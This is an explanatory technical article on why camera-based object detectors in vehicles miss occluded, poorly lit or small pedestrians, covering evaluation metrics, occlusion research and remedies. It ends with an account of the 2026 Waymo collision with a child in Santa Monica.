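# How occlusion, lighting, pose and scale affect object detectors used for navigation

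## How an object detector works and how its errors are measured

An object detector is a computer model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label ("pedestrian", "car") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Cars, delivery robots and drones run detectors on their camera images many times a second to find the people, vehicles and obstacles they have to avoid. Almost all current detectors are neural networks, programs whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from example images.

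Detectors fail more often under four conditions. Occlusion means that something hides part of an object from the camera. Lighting causes failures when darkness, glare or strong contrast leaves too little difference between the object's pixels and those around them. Pose is the object's orientation towards the camera and, for people and animals, the arrangement of the limbs. Scale is the object's size in the image, measured in pixels, and it shrinks with distance. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of camera systems for road safety, lists dense crowds, severe occlusion and low light as continuing difficulties in finding pedestrians and cyclists. Better training images remove some of these failures, but others remain because the image lacks the information any detector would need.

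### From pixels to boxes

A car's front camera photographs a street with parked cars and a few pedestrians. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current detector that processes such an image in about 2 to 12 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics chip, depending on the size of the model. The detector receives the image as 640 by 640 pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue.

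Layers of small filters pass over these numbers. Early filters respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones respond to combinations such as a wheel or a pair of legs. The filters produce a feature map, a grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers summarising one patch of the image. YOLO26 uses three feature maps, with one cell for every 8, 16 or 32 pixels in each direction. On a 640 × 640 pixel image, that gives grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, or 8,400 cells in all. The detector finds small objects mainly with the finest grid and large ones mainly with the coarsest.

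For each cell, the detector predicts one candidate box, with four numbers for its position and size and one score for each object class. Most of the 8,400 candidates lie on road, sky or buildings and score close to zero. A pedestrian covers several cells, many of which produce nearly the same box.

Two steps reduce the candidates to a usable list. First, the software discards any box whose confidence score is below a threshold. A lower threshold keeps more real objects but also more false alarms, and there is no standard value. *Perception component reference implementation design*, documentation for the open-source driving system Autoware, gives 0.2 for one of its camera detectors and 0.35 for its main lidar detector (lidar measures distance with laser pulses).

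The second step is non-maximum suppression (NMS), which removes duplicates:

1. Take the remaining box with the highest score and keep it.
2. Delete every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount.
3. Repeat with the next-highest box until none is left.

NMS treats two strongly overlapping boxes as the same object, which can be wrong when two people stand close together. YOLO26 skips NMS by default. It uses a second set of output layers trained to give only one high-scoring box per object, with at most 300 boxes per image. Its average precision, the accuracy score derived below, is 0.6 to 0.8 points lower than that of the version that uses NMS.

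YOLO26 is a one-stage detector, which means it predicts boxes and classes in a single pass over the feature maps. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might contain an object, then classify each region and refine its box, which takes longer. Transformer detectors, which began with DETR, start from a fixed set of "queries". Each query gathers information from across the image and returns one object or nothing. Training pairs every real object with exactly one query, so these models need no NMS.

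One-stage and transformer detectors are both in use in 2026. Jocher and colleagues call the YOLO family the most widely deployed real-time detectors in industry, though they work for Ultralytics, which sells YOLO26. Zhang and colleagues also find that convolutional (filter-based) detectors remain widely adopted while transformers gain prominence. On COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs, the largest YOLO26 model reaches an average precision of 57.5 out of 100. The transformer detector in *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) was the first real-time detector to pass 60.

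Driving systems often combine several detectors. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists YOLOX, a one-stage model that draws boxes in the image, and three other camera models that locate objects in three dimensions. One of these three, BEVFormer, is a transformer that Autoware's *From BEVDet to BEVFormer* (2025) presents as part of a move towards cameras. Autoware's default configuration still relies on lidar, and the camera detectors are optional.

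### What the training images teach

To train a detector, people draw boxes around the objects in many thousands of images and label them. The network predicts boxes for these images, a formula called the loss measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss. After many passes through the images, the weights encode whatever patterns separated pedestrians from background in those images. If nearly all the pedestrians stand upright in daylight, weights that respond only to upright figures in daylight give a low loss, so the procedure does not push the weights to respond to a person crouching at night.

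A detector may learn nothing from an example in its training set. In earlier YOLO models, training assigned an object only to cells whose centres lay inside its box. A box less than 8 pixels across might contain no centre, in which case the object had no effect on the weights. Jocher and colleagues corrected this by treating any side shorter than 8 pixels as 16 pixels long when choosing cells. In their test, the average precision for small objects rose modestly, from 29.0 to 29.6.

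Distribution shift is a difference between the training images and the images a detector processes in use. It can come from a new city, a different camera, an unusual season or a different mix of objects. Robinson and colleagues argue that recent detectors fit COCO too closely because their designers tuned the architecture and training schedule to that benchmark. They report that YOLOv8, a popular earlier model, generalises poorly to datasets that differ from COCO in the number of images, classes or objects per image. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work well on a street that looks unlike the benchmark images.

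The direct remedy is to collect more varied images. Developers often train on a large general collection and then fine-tune, which means continuing the training on a smaller, more specific set. A cheaper remedy is data augmentation, which alters training images or makes new ones from them to add variation. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of their street images. The YOLO26 recipe also joins several images into a mosaic, blends pairs of images and pastes objects from one scene into another.

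Each alteration to the training images reflects an assumption about what the detector will encounter. Robinson and colleagues use only horizontal flips and random crops. They avoid flipping images upside down, which other developers do to enlarge small datasets. They point out that a car's detector trained on upside-down people might report reflections in puddles as pedestrians.

### Counting the errors

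Scoring a detector requires a rule for when a box is good enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes share ÷ area that they cover together

Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector returns a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the error is 20 pixels, half the box's width, the IoU falls to 0.33. Many benchmarks require an IoU of at least 0.5 to count a detection as correct.

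The matching procedure in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detectors, is typical. The evaluation software takes the detections in order of confidence and pairs each with the real object it overlaps most, provided the IoU is at least 0.5. A successful pair is a true positive. A detection without a partner is a false positive, and so is a second detection of the same person. Any real object left over is a false negative, or miss. Three ratios follow:

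- Precision = true positives ÷ all detections
- Recall = true positives ÷ all real objects
- Miss rate = false negatives ÷ all real objects = 1 − recall

In the following invented example, the street contains five pedestrians, A to E, and the detector returns six boxes.

| Detection | Confidence | Best IoU | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 (A) | true positive | 1.00 | 0.2 |
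| 2 | 0.90 | 0.78 (B) | true positive | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 (a litter bin) | false positive | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 (C) | true positive | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.40 (D) | false positive | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.55 (E) | true positive | 0.67 | 0.8 |

Only the first four boxes meet a confidence threshold of 0.5. Precision is then 0.75 and the miss rate is 0.4, because the detector misses D and E. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 adds E and cuts the miss rate to 0.2, but also adds one more false positive. The same network can have very different miss rates at different thresholds, so a miss rate means little without its threshold. For pedestrians, *Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) recommends prioritizing recall.

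Average precision (AP) summarises performance across all confidence thresholds as the area under the curve of precision against recall. In the example, each true positive adds 0.2 to recall and the fifth pedestrian adds nothing, so AP = 0.2 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67) = 0.68. With an IoU limit of 0.75, only detections 1 and 2 would count and AP would drop to 0.40, although the boxes are the same. COCO averages AP over ten IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95, which is one reason good detectors score below 60% there. The mean AP over all classes is called mAP, though many papers also call this AP.

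Pedestrian benchmarks prefer the log-average miss rate. Evaluators adjust the threshold until the detector produces a set number of false alarms per image, record the miss rate, and repeat this for nine settings spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from one false alarm in 100 images to one in every image. The score is the geometric mean of the nine miss rates:

log-average miss rate = exp[(ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉) ÷ 9]

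A lower miss rate is better. A geometric mean gives more weight to low values than an ordinary average does. For miss rates of 0.1 and 0.4, the geometric mean is 0.2 and the ordinary average is 0.25.

These scores count errors the same way even when they affect the vehicle differently. Pedestrian D counts as a miss, but the vehicle still receives a box near D, which may be enough to make it slow down. The danger is that a badly placed box could make the vehicle estimate the person's distance or path wrongly. If a detector puts an accurate box around a cyclist but labels it "car", the benchmark records a missed cyclist and a false car. The vehicle can still respond to the obstacle, but it may predict the cyclist's movement badly. If the detector misses an object completely, the vehicle gets no information about it from the camera.

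Feifel and colleagues tested how much such distinctions change the ranking of detectors. They trained 44 pedestrian detectors, 11 for each of four designs, and evaluated them on CityPersons, a benchmark of European street scenes. They calculated the standard score and a second score that covered only clearly visible pedestrians within 22 metres, roughly the distance a car needs to stop from 30 km/h on a slippery road. The second score counted only "ghost detections", boxes unrelated to any real pedestrian, as false alarms. The design that came second on the standard score came last on the new one. The researchers counted 1,269 clearly visible pedestrians in the background and 348 in the foreground, so a detector can rank higher on the standard score by finding distant people who are in no immediate danger.

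### Late detections and runs of misses

AP and the log-average miss rate take no account of time, because both score each video frame as a separate image. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) point out in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* that a detector that finds an object only in the second half of its appearance gets the same AP as one that finds it in every other frame. When they deleted the first five detections of each object from a detector's output, the mAP fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, while the average delay before an object's first detection grew from 9.0 to 13.8 frames.

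Slow computation adds to this delay. *ADPerf* (2025), a study of open-source driving software, measured a three-dimensional obstacle detector that processed only 8.6 of the 20 frames that arrived each second. *SPARK* (2026) notes that nuScenes, a major driving benchmark, leaves detection latency out of its scores. *Bend the Clock* (2026) describes an alternative, streaming AP, which compares the latest available output with the scene at that moment. An output that is correct only for an earlier scene therefore counts as an error.

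The cost of a delay follows from the formula for stopping distance:

d = vt + v²/2a

Here v is the speed, t the time from the object's appearance until the brakes act, and a the deceleration. The first term is the distance covered before braking, and the second is the distance covered during braking. HyperPhysics' *Auto stopping distance* gives 7.8 m/s² as the deceleration on a dry road under the best conditions. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, braking takes 12.4 metres. With the 0.4 seconds of processing time that Feifel and colleagues use, the total is 17.9 metres.

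If the detection comes half a second later, the car travels another 6.9 metres before braking and needs 24.9 metres to stop. It reaches a pedestrian 18 metres away at about 37 km/h, when it would otherwise have stopped just in time. The extra distance depends only on the car's speed and the delay, so better tyres or brakes would not reduce it.

Once a vehicle has detected an object, a single missed frame rarely causes such a delay. The detector passes its boxes to a tracker, software that links them across frames and estimates how each object moves. If the detector misses an object briefly, Autoware's tracker keeps the object and predicts its position, publishing an updated list ten times a second. After a long run of misses, the tracker drops the object. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle.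 The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. At the paper's figures of 40 km/h and ten frames a second, those 14 frames last 1.4 seconds, and the car travels almost 16 metres in that time.

Misses before the first detection are harder to correct than later ones, because the tracker has no track to extend yet. *CaTDet* (2018) notes that later gaps can often be filled in, but the first detection determines the response time. Safety software may add further delay. The warning system in *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation* (2025) waits for several consecutive detections before raising an alarm, to suppress false warnings. It also waits for several consecutive absences before ending the alarm.

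How often long runs of misses occur depends on whether the misses are independent. With a miss rate of 0.2 and independent frames, the chance of missing an object in nine given frames in a row would be about one in two million. But real misses cluster. Mao and colleagues found that most delays roughly followed the pattern expected from independent misses, but that far more objects than expected had extremely long delays. Some objects are hard to detect in every frame. A parked van hides the same pedestrian for a second or more, and a low sun does not move between frames, so the conditions that raise the miss rate also tend to produce runs too long for a tracker to bridge.

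At higher speeds, even a short gap in detection can lead to a collision. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examined cases where the vehicle ahead vanishes from a car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds. In highway driving, 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The vehicle had reappeared by then, but the controller treated it as a new object and started braking an average of 0.6 seconds late.

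## Partly hidden pedestrians: measuring what detectors miss

Pedestrians in traffic are often partly hidden, which researchers call partial occlusion. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of video filmed from a car around Los Angeles, in which more than 70% of the pedestrians were at least partly hidden in one or more frames. Researchers have tried to measure how much of a person must be visible for a detector to find them.

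### How occlusion causes a miss

A detector trained mostly on whole people gives a high score when its filters respond to a head, a torso and two legs in the usual arrangement. If a car's bonnet covers the legs, the feature map in that area encodes the bonnet instead, and the person's score may drop below the confidence threshold.

The obstacle also affects the cells that describe the visible parts. Each layer of filters combines neighbouring cells, so after several layers the numbers for a visible shoulder depend partly on the van beside it. *Occlusion Handling in Generic Object Detection* (Saleh, Szénási and Vámossy, 2021), a review, lists this contamination among the main problems for neural networks. The mixing is especially confusing in a crowd, because the added features belong to another person. *PedHunter* (Chi, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives this as a reason detectors struggle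 to tell adjacent pedestrians apart.

Even if the detector finds both of two overlapping people, NMS may delete one of them. Take two pedestrians whose boxes are each 40 pixels wide and 100 high, one 10 pixels to the right of the other. Boxes with this offset have an IoU of 0.6, as in the earlier example of a misplaced box. With an NMS threshold of 0.5, the software deletes the lower-scoring one. For two equal boxes side by side, with width w and offset d, the general formula is:

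IoU = (w − d) ÷ (w + d)

NMS therefore deletes one person's box whenever the offset is less than a third of the width, here about 13 pixels. A threshold of 0.7 would keep both boxes here, because NMS would then delete one only if the offset were below about 7 pixels. But it would also leave more duplicate boxes around single people.

*Repulsion Loss* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2017) points out that the predicted box for the person behind tends to drift towards the similar-looking person in front. Suppose the two people are 16 pixels apart. Their true boxes have an IoU of 0.43, so NMS should keep both. If the rear person's predicted box drifts 6 pixels towards the front person, it still has an IoU of 0.74 with its own target, enough to count as correct. But its IoU with the front person's box is now 0.6, so NMS deletes it.

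In the validation images of CityPersons, Wang and colleagues found that 26.4% of pedestrians overlapped another with an IoU above 0.3. They then examined which of 1,579 pedestrians, all at most 35% hidden, a Faster R-CNN detector missed. Those at least 10% hidden made up 51% of the group and about 60% of the misses. Within this hidden group, 59% of all pedestrians and nearly 60% of those missed overlapped another pedestrian, so being hidden by a person seemed hardly more likely to cause a miss than being hidden by a car or a post.

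Lowering the confidence threshold raised the number of false alarms from 100 to 500 and the crowd cases' share of the remaining misses from 60.7% to 69.2%. Suppression would produce this pattern, because a lower threshold brings back weak boxes but NMS still deletes those that overlap a stronger one.

Detectors that work without NMS still miss many people in crowds. *DensePed-Lite* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested small, fast detectors on CrowdHuman, a collection of crowded photographs with about 23 people each. YOLO26 and the transformer D-FINE, which do not need NMS, found 67.1% and 68.2% of the people. YOLO11, which uses NMS, found 67.8%, and the much older Faster R-CNN found 68.0%. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of NMS, but the similar results suggest that missing and mixed features cause many of the missed detections.

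### Measuring how much of a person is hidden

Most benchmarks sort pedestrians into two or three occlusion groups, but they draw the boundaries in different places. Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues (2022), in *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification*, collected the definitions, including these:

| Benchmark | "Partial" | "Heavy" |
|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | under 35% | 35–75% |
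| Caltech Pedestrian | 1–35% | 35–80% |
| Tsinghua-Daimler | 10–40% | 41–80% |
| OVIS | up to 50% | over 50% |
| EuroCity Persons | 40–80% | over 80% |
| KITTI | "partially occluded" | "difficult to see" |

A person who is 45% hidden is labelled "heavy" on CityPersons and "partial" on EuroCity Persons. On EuroCity Persons, "heavy" means more than 80% hidden, so a detector that works equally well on both benchmarks could still get a much worse "heavy" score there. The label's meaning can vary even within one benchmark. Wang and colleagues (2017) and Feifel and colleagues both use "heavy" on CityPersons for everyone more than 35% hidden, with no upper limit. On KITTI, a set of street images from Karlsruhe, Germany, annotators chose a category by eye, without any percentage.

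The occlusion percentages are rough. CityPersons annotators mark the top of the head and the point between the feet, guessing if they cannot see them, and software draws a full-body box whose width is always 0.41 times its height. The annotators also draw a box around the visible part. The occlusion level is one minus the ratio of the visible box's area to the full box's area. If a lamp post crosses the middle of a person's body, the visible box still spans the whole body, so the calculated occlusion can be zero.

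Gilroy's group replaced the two boxes with a count of visible body parts:

1. A neural network locates 17 keypoints on the person, such as the eyes, shoulders, hips and ankles, and gives each a visibility score.
2. Software rejects keypoints with a low score and those outside the person's visible outline, which a second network traces.
3. The remaining keypoints determine which body parts count as visible. The upper left leg, for example, needs both the left hip and the left knee.
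4. Each part stands for a fixed share of the body's surface: 9% for the head, 18% each for the upper and lower torso, 4.5% for each of the four arm segments and 9% for each of the four leg segments.

The shares come from the "rule of nines", which doctors use to estimate the extent of burns. If a wall hides a person's knees and ankles but not the hips, all four leg segments count as hidden, which gives an occlusion level of 36%. A slightly higher wall that also hides the hips raises the level to 54%. The measure therefore changes in jumps, but the result is the same whoever applies it. Unlike earlier methods, it also covers cases where one part of the body hides another. On 200 images with pasted obstacles, it came closer to the true share of hidden pixels than the CityPersons method did.

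### Seven detectors at every occlusion level

Gilroy and colleagues used this measure to build a test set of 820 people in 724 images. It has ten occlusion levels, from 0–9% to 90–99%, with at least 55 people in each. Some of the obstacles are real and others were pasted in. They ran seven detectors, all trained on COCO, and scored them with COCO's version of AP.

| Detector | Design | AP over all levels |
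|---|---|---|
| CenterNet | finds the object's centre, then its size | 0.533 |
| SSDlite | one-stage | 0.464 |
| SSD | one-stage | 0.412 |
| Mask R-CNN | two-stage | 0.411 |
| R-FCN | two-stage | 0.411 |
| Faster R-CNN | two-stage | 0.398 |
| RetinaNet | one-stage | 0.361 |

Every detector became less accurate as occlusion increased, but the decline began at different levels of occlusion. Most detectors found a markedly smaller share of people once more than half the body was hidden. RetinaNet began to fail at 30% occlusion, and above that it missed more people than any other detector. SSD and SSDlite still found a very high share at 60%. CenterNet had the highest AP up to 80% occlusion, and Mask R-CNN above that.

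The two SSD models found so many hidden people partly because they returned so many boxes, including roughly 100 times as many false alarms as Faster R-CNN and R-FCN. For one partly hidden pedestrian, SSD returned 84 boxes, and the only correct one had a confidence of 22%. Faster R-CNN returned four boxes, and the correct one had a confidence of 88%. A vehicle that ignored boxes below 35%, one of the thresholds in Autoware's documentation, would miss this pedestrian with SSD but detect them with Faster R-CNN.

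The researchers also tested whether detectors depend on seeing the head by running three of them separately on images of 568 people with a visible head and 252 without. Accuracy fell with rising occlusion in both groups, so none of the three seems to rely on the head alone, though some joints may matter more than others.

With as few as 55 people per level, one person can change the share found by almost two percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring levels mean little. The overall decline is much clearer. The same detectors also did worse with each successive KITTI category, but many of the hidden people in KITTI are also small or badly lit. The new test set makes it easier to attribute the decline to occlusion.

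### Recent evidence from street images

The type of obstacle determines which remedies can work. Using labels that assign every pixel of the CityPersons validation images to an object, Feifel and colleagues counted 364 pedestrians hidden by the environment (cars, signs, plants or the edge of the image), 438 hidden by other people and 130 hidden by both. Better handling of overlapping people could help detectors find the last two groups, but not someone standing alone behind a car. The researchers calculated miss rates only for clearly visible people, so they did not measure which type of obstacle makes pedestrians harder to detect.

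F2DNet was the best of the ten detectors in their survey of results published by 2022. Its log-average miss rate was 8.7% for people at most 35% hidden and 32.6% for those more than 35% hidden. Most of the other detectors had rates above 40% for the more hidden group.

In *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026), the largest version of YOLOv8 missed 3% of the fully visible pedestrians in KITTI test images, 10% of the partly occluded and 27% of the largely occluded. Greater distance may explain some of this difference, since the detected pedestrians with some occlusion were 16.9 metres away on average and the fully visible ones 13.2 metres. However, the test favoured the detector, because its training images came from the same streets and camera.

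Occlusion also affected the boxes of people the detector did find. For 15% of the largely occluded pedestrians, the box was more than 10% too short, compared with 1% of the visible ones. Some systems estimate distance from the height of the box, so a box 10% too short makes a person appear 11% farther away.

### Changing the labels, the model or the loss

One remedy is to give the detector more information about the visible parts during training. Chi and colleagues had annotators draw an extra box around each pedestrian's head, the part that other people hide least often. Their network learned to mark both the head and the whole body, but they removed the head-marking layers after training, so the detector runs no slower. They also required training boxes to fit more closely and erased parts of pedestrians in the training images. Together, the three changes cut the log-average miss rate from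 11.7% to 8.3% on the less occluded people in CityPersons, and from 46.8% to 39.5% on CrowdHuman.

Another approach is to train separate models for parts of the body. Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*, trained three small YOLO detectors on KITTI: one for whole pedestrians, one for upper halves and one for lower halves. They then pasted either a cardboard box over each person's upper body or a brick wall over the lower body. The table gives the AP for pedestrians:

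| Test images | Whole body | Upper half | Lower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.874 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Box over upper body | 0.791 | 0.584 | 0.787 |
| Wall over lower body | 0.817 | 0.823 | 0.638 |

The half-body detectors hardly improved on the whole-body detector, even when their half of the body was fully visible. The whole-body detector had evidently learned to recognise people from incomplete evidence. The lower-half detector did give higher confidence scores when the cardboard box hid the upper body, averaging 0.77 against 0.70 for the whole-body detector, and this difference could keep a detection above a threshold. Running additional networks takes more computing time, so the paper suggests using them only when the main detector is unsure.

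CompositionalNet, a more elaborate model of parts, is designed to ignore regions that belong to an obstacle when it classifies an object. Its developers reported that it beat standard networks on partly hidden vehicles, but it did worse in an independent test. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) tested it on real occlusions of 23 kinds of object. For objects more than half hidden, it named 44% correctly, compared with 59% for ResNet-50, a standard network. It was also worse on fully visible objects, which suggests that the method does not suit varied images. The test covered only classification, so the networks named objects in cropped images and did not have to find them first.

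Wang and colleagues' 2017 remedy, repulsion loss, addresses overlapping people directly. Ordinary training penalises a box for its distance from its own target but adds nothing if the box drifts onto a neighbour. Wang and colleagues added two terms to the loss:

L = L(own target) + 0.5 × L(neighbour) + 0.5 × L(other boxes)

The neighbour term penalises a predicted box for overlapping another person's true box, and the last term penalises overlap between predicted boxes that belong to different people. In its most effective form, the neighbour term is −ln(1 − g), where g is the share of the neighbour's true box that the predicted box covers. In the earlier example, when the predicted box drifts from 16 pixels away from the neighbour to 10, g rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and the penalty from 0.92 to 1.39. The higher penalty pushes the box back during training, while the first term stops it from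 moving too far the other way.

On CityPersons, the two added terms reduced the log-average miss rate from 60.6% to 56.9% for people more than 35% hidden and from 18.6% to 16.8% for those 10–35% hidden. The rate barely changed for people who were almost fully visible, from 7.9% to 7.6%. Enlarging the images by half lowered the rate for the most hidden group by another 4 percentage points, to 52.9%, which is about as much as the added terms had lowered it.

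### Erasing parts of people and pasting in others

Chi and colleagues note that more than half of the pedestrians in CityPersons are less than 20% hidden, so a detector trained on them has few harder examples to learn from. Random erasing creates such examples by blanking out parts of the training images. Chi and colleagues' version divides each pedestrian into a head, two halves of the upper body and two legs. For half of the pedestrians, it fills one part other than the head with a uniform colour.

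Onyenweaku and colleagues tested several kinds of erasing, training each version three times. On KITTI, GridMask, which blanks out a regular grid of squares, raised AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 by 0.009 overall and by 0.041 on the hard cases. On CityPersons, a similar method that hides random patches barely changed AP, raising it by 0.001 overall and lowering it by 0.004 on the hard cases.

Copy-paste augmentation puts more realistic objects in front of people. The software cuts objects out of some training images along their outlines and pastes them into others, creating new combinations and overlaps. The technique does not slow down the finished model. Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues showed in *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation* (2020) that it improves accuracy on COCO and on LVIS, a benchmark with many rare objects, though they were not specifically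 trying to solve occlusion.

Deng, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Crowded Object Detection via Copy-Paste*, adapted the method to crowds. Their software chooses up to three people in an image and pastes up to five others of similar size around each one, so that they overlap. For the pasted figures, they used 1,000 cut-outs of people whom nothing hid in the original photographs. They compared several kinds of augmentation with a Faster R-CNN detector on CrowdHuman:

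| Training images | Log-average miss rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 42.5% |
| Mosaic (several images joined into one) | 43.7% |
| Simple Copy-Paste | 41.9% |
| People pasted at random positions | 42.0% |
| People pasted into overlapping groups | 41.1% |
| Overlapping groups plus two further steps | 40.2% |

Placing people in groups helped three times as much as scattering the same number at random, so the overlaps themselves contributed to the gain. Mosaic made the detector worse. Many people in CrowdHuman extend beyond the edge of the photograph, and Deng and colleagues attribute the decline to mosaic cutting these people off at the joins.

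One of the two further steps trains the detector to give a covered person the same score as an uncovered copy of that person. The other changes NMS. The pasting software records which person is in front, so the detector can learn to predict how much others cover each person. This number, the overlay depth, is 1 plus the share of the person's box that others cover. In the example of two boxes 10 pixels apart, the front person has an overlay depth of 1 and the rear person 1.75.

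The modified NMS deletes an overlapping box only if the difference in overlay depth is at most 0.001 × e^(10 × IoU). For an IoU of 0.6, this limit is 0.40. The two people's overlay depths differ by 0.75, so NMS keeps both boxes. A duplicate box around the front person would have nearly the same overlay depth as the original, so NMS would still delete it. Even with perfect predictions, the rule fails for people less than about 8 pixels apart, because the limit rises steeply with IoU. The modified NMS lowered the miss rate by 0.6 points.

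On CityPersons, the complete method reduced the miss rate for heavily occluded people from 52.1% to 48.5%, and for people at most 35% hidden from 11.2% to 10.0%. Like repulsion loss, it helped but still missed roughly half of the heavily occluded people on this measure.

### Whether synthetic occluders help with real ones

Pasted people and blank squares look unlike a real pedestrian behind a real car, so a detector trained with them might learn to handle only artificial occlusion. Deng and colleagues' results suggest that some of the learning transfers, since the people in their test images overlap naturally. They also trained a detector on COCO photographs, in which people are mostly spread out, and tested it on CrowdHuman. Pasting people into the training photographs reduced its miss rate from 53.5% to 50.1%. The same kind of detector trained on CrowdHuman without pasting reached 42.5%.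 Synthetic crowds closed about three tenths of the gap, though the two training sets also differ in other ways.

Onyenweaku and colleagues also tested their KITTI-trained detectors on 350 street images that they labelled from Lagos, Nigeria. The standard detector's AP fell from 0.88 on KITTI to 0.45 in Lagos. The version with GridMask, which had done better on KITTI, scored 0.42. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, so erasing probably made no difference. A detector trained without erasing on the more varied images of CityPersons scored 0.74 in Lagos. The Lagos labels do not record occlusion, so the test cannot measure performance on partly hidden pedestrians separately, but it gives no sign that the benefit of erasing extends to another city.

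Saleh and colleagues describe a similar limit for TDAPNet, a classification network designed to filter out the features of obstacles. In later experiments, it was less reliable on real occlusion than on artificial. Kassaw and colleagues had mixed results with another method that performed well in its original study. They suggest that the original result may have depended on training and testing with the same artificial obstacles.

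A developer can use synthetic obstacles pasted into images to choose between models, but not to predict the miss rate on a real street. Kassaw and colleagues ranked 14 classification models on images with real occlusion and on images with pasted boxes, textures, noise or objects. The rankings agreed far more closely than expected by chance, and models that changed position usually moved only one or two places.

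Kassaw and colleagues also asked 20 people to name the objects, to estimate how much information the images still held. The best models did only modestly worse than the people, so for solid obstacles, much of the lost accuracy probably reflects missing information, which better training cannot restore. The gap was much wider for objects seen through fences or leaves, where small visible pieces are scattered over the whole object. People could still put these pieces together, so better models or training might be able to use the information that remains.

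Even if a detector cannot recover the hidden part of a person, a vehicle could still benefit from knowing that something is hidden. Onyenweaku and colleagues detect occlusion by comparing two distance estimates. One is based on the height of the person's bounding box, which usually covers the whole body even when part of it is hidden. The other comes from a network that estimates the distance to each visible surface, and the nearest surface in the box often belongs to the obstacle. For one hidden pedestrian, the box height gave 20.8 metres and the network gave 13.6 metres. The comparison identified the occluded pedestrian in 91% of pairs containing one heavily occluded and one fully visible pedestrian.

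A vehicle could slow down when the two estimates disagree. However, the distance network takes about six seconds per image on a laptop processor. The method also needs a box from the detector, so it gives no warning about the 27% of largely occluded pedestrians the detector missed.

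## A child stepping out between stopped cars: Santa Monica, 2026

A detector cannot find a person who is completely hidden from the camera. On 23 January 2026, a driverless car operated by Waymo, an Alphabet company, hit a nine-year-old girl who had crossed between two stopped vehicles near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. Waymo says its software reacted at once. Critics ask whether the car should have been going more slowly before she appeared.

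### The collision on 24th Street

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes in the United States but does not regulate vehicles, published its preliminary findings in March. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) draws on video from a school security camera and from the car.

At about 8:30 a.m., the car dropped off a passenger in front of the school on Pearl Street. It then turned left into 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph (27 km/h) with nobody inside. The sky was clear and the road dry. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing for the stop sign at Pearl Street.

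The girl got out of the fifth vehicle by its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car's lane. She moved to the front of the vehicle and crossed quickly behind the one ahead, a Chevrolet Suburban, which is a large SUV. The Waymo car was passing the queue from its front end, so the Suburban stood between the car and the girl. She entered the lane from the car's left. The car braked but hit her near its right headlight, which suggests she had already crossed most of the car's width. She fell, and the car stopped almost immediately. She then walked to the kerb.

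The speed limit at that point was 25 mph, but a school zone with a 15 mph limit had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash. The NTSB has not established this, and the published figures do not prove it. A car leaving the school zone at 15 mph could reach 17 mph within 8 metres by accelerating gently, at 0.8 m/s².

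The official accounts differ on why the other vehicles were stopped there. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened its own investigation five days after the crash. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes a "double parked SUV", while the NTSB later described a queue at a stop sign. The Suburban would have blocked the view equally well either way, but double-parked cars outside a school are a clearer sign that children may be getting out.

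Police said the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard on duty, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

### Waymo's comparison with a human driver

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo also claims, based on its own computer model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB has not confirmed any of these claims.

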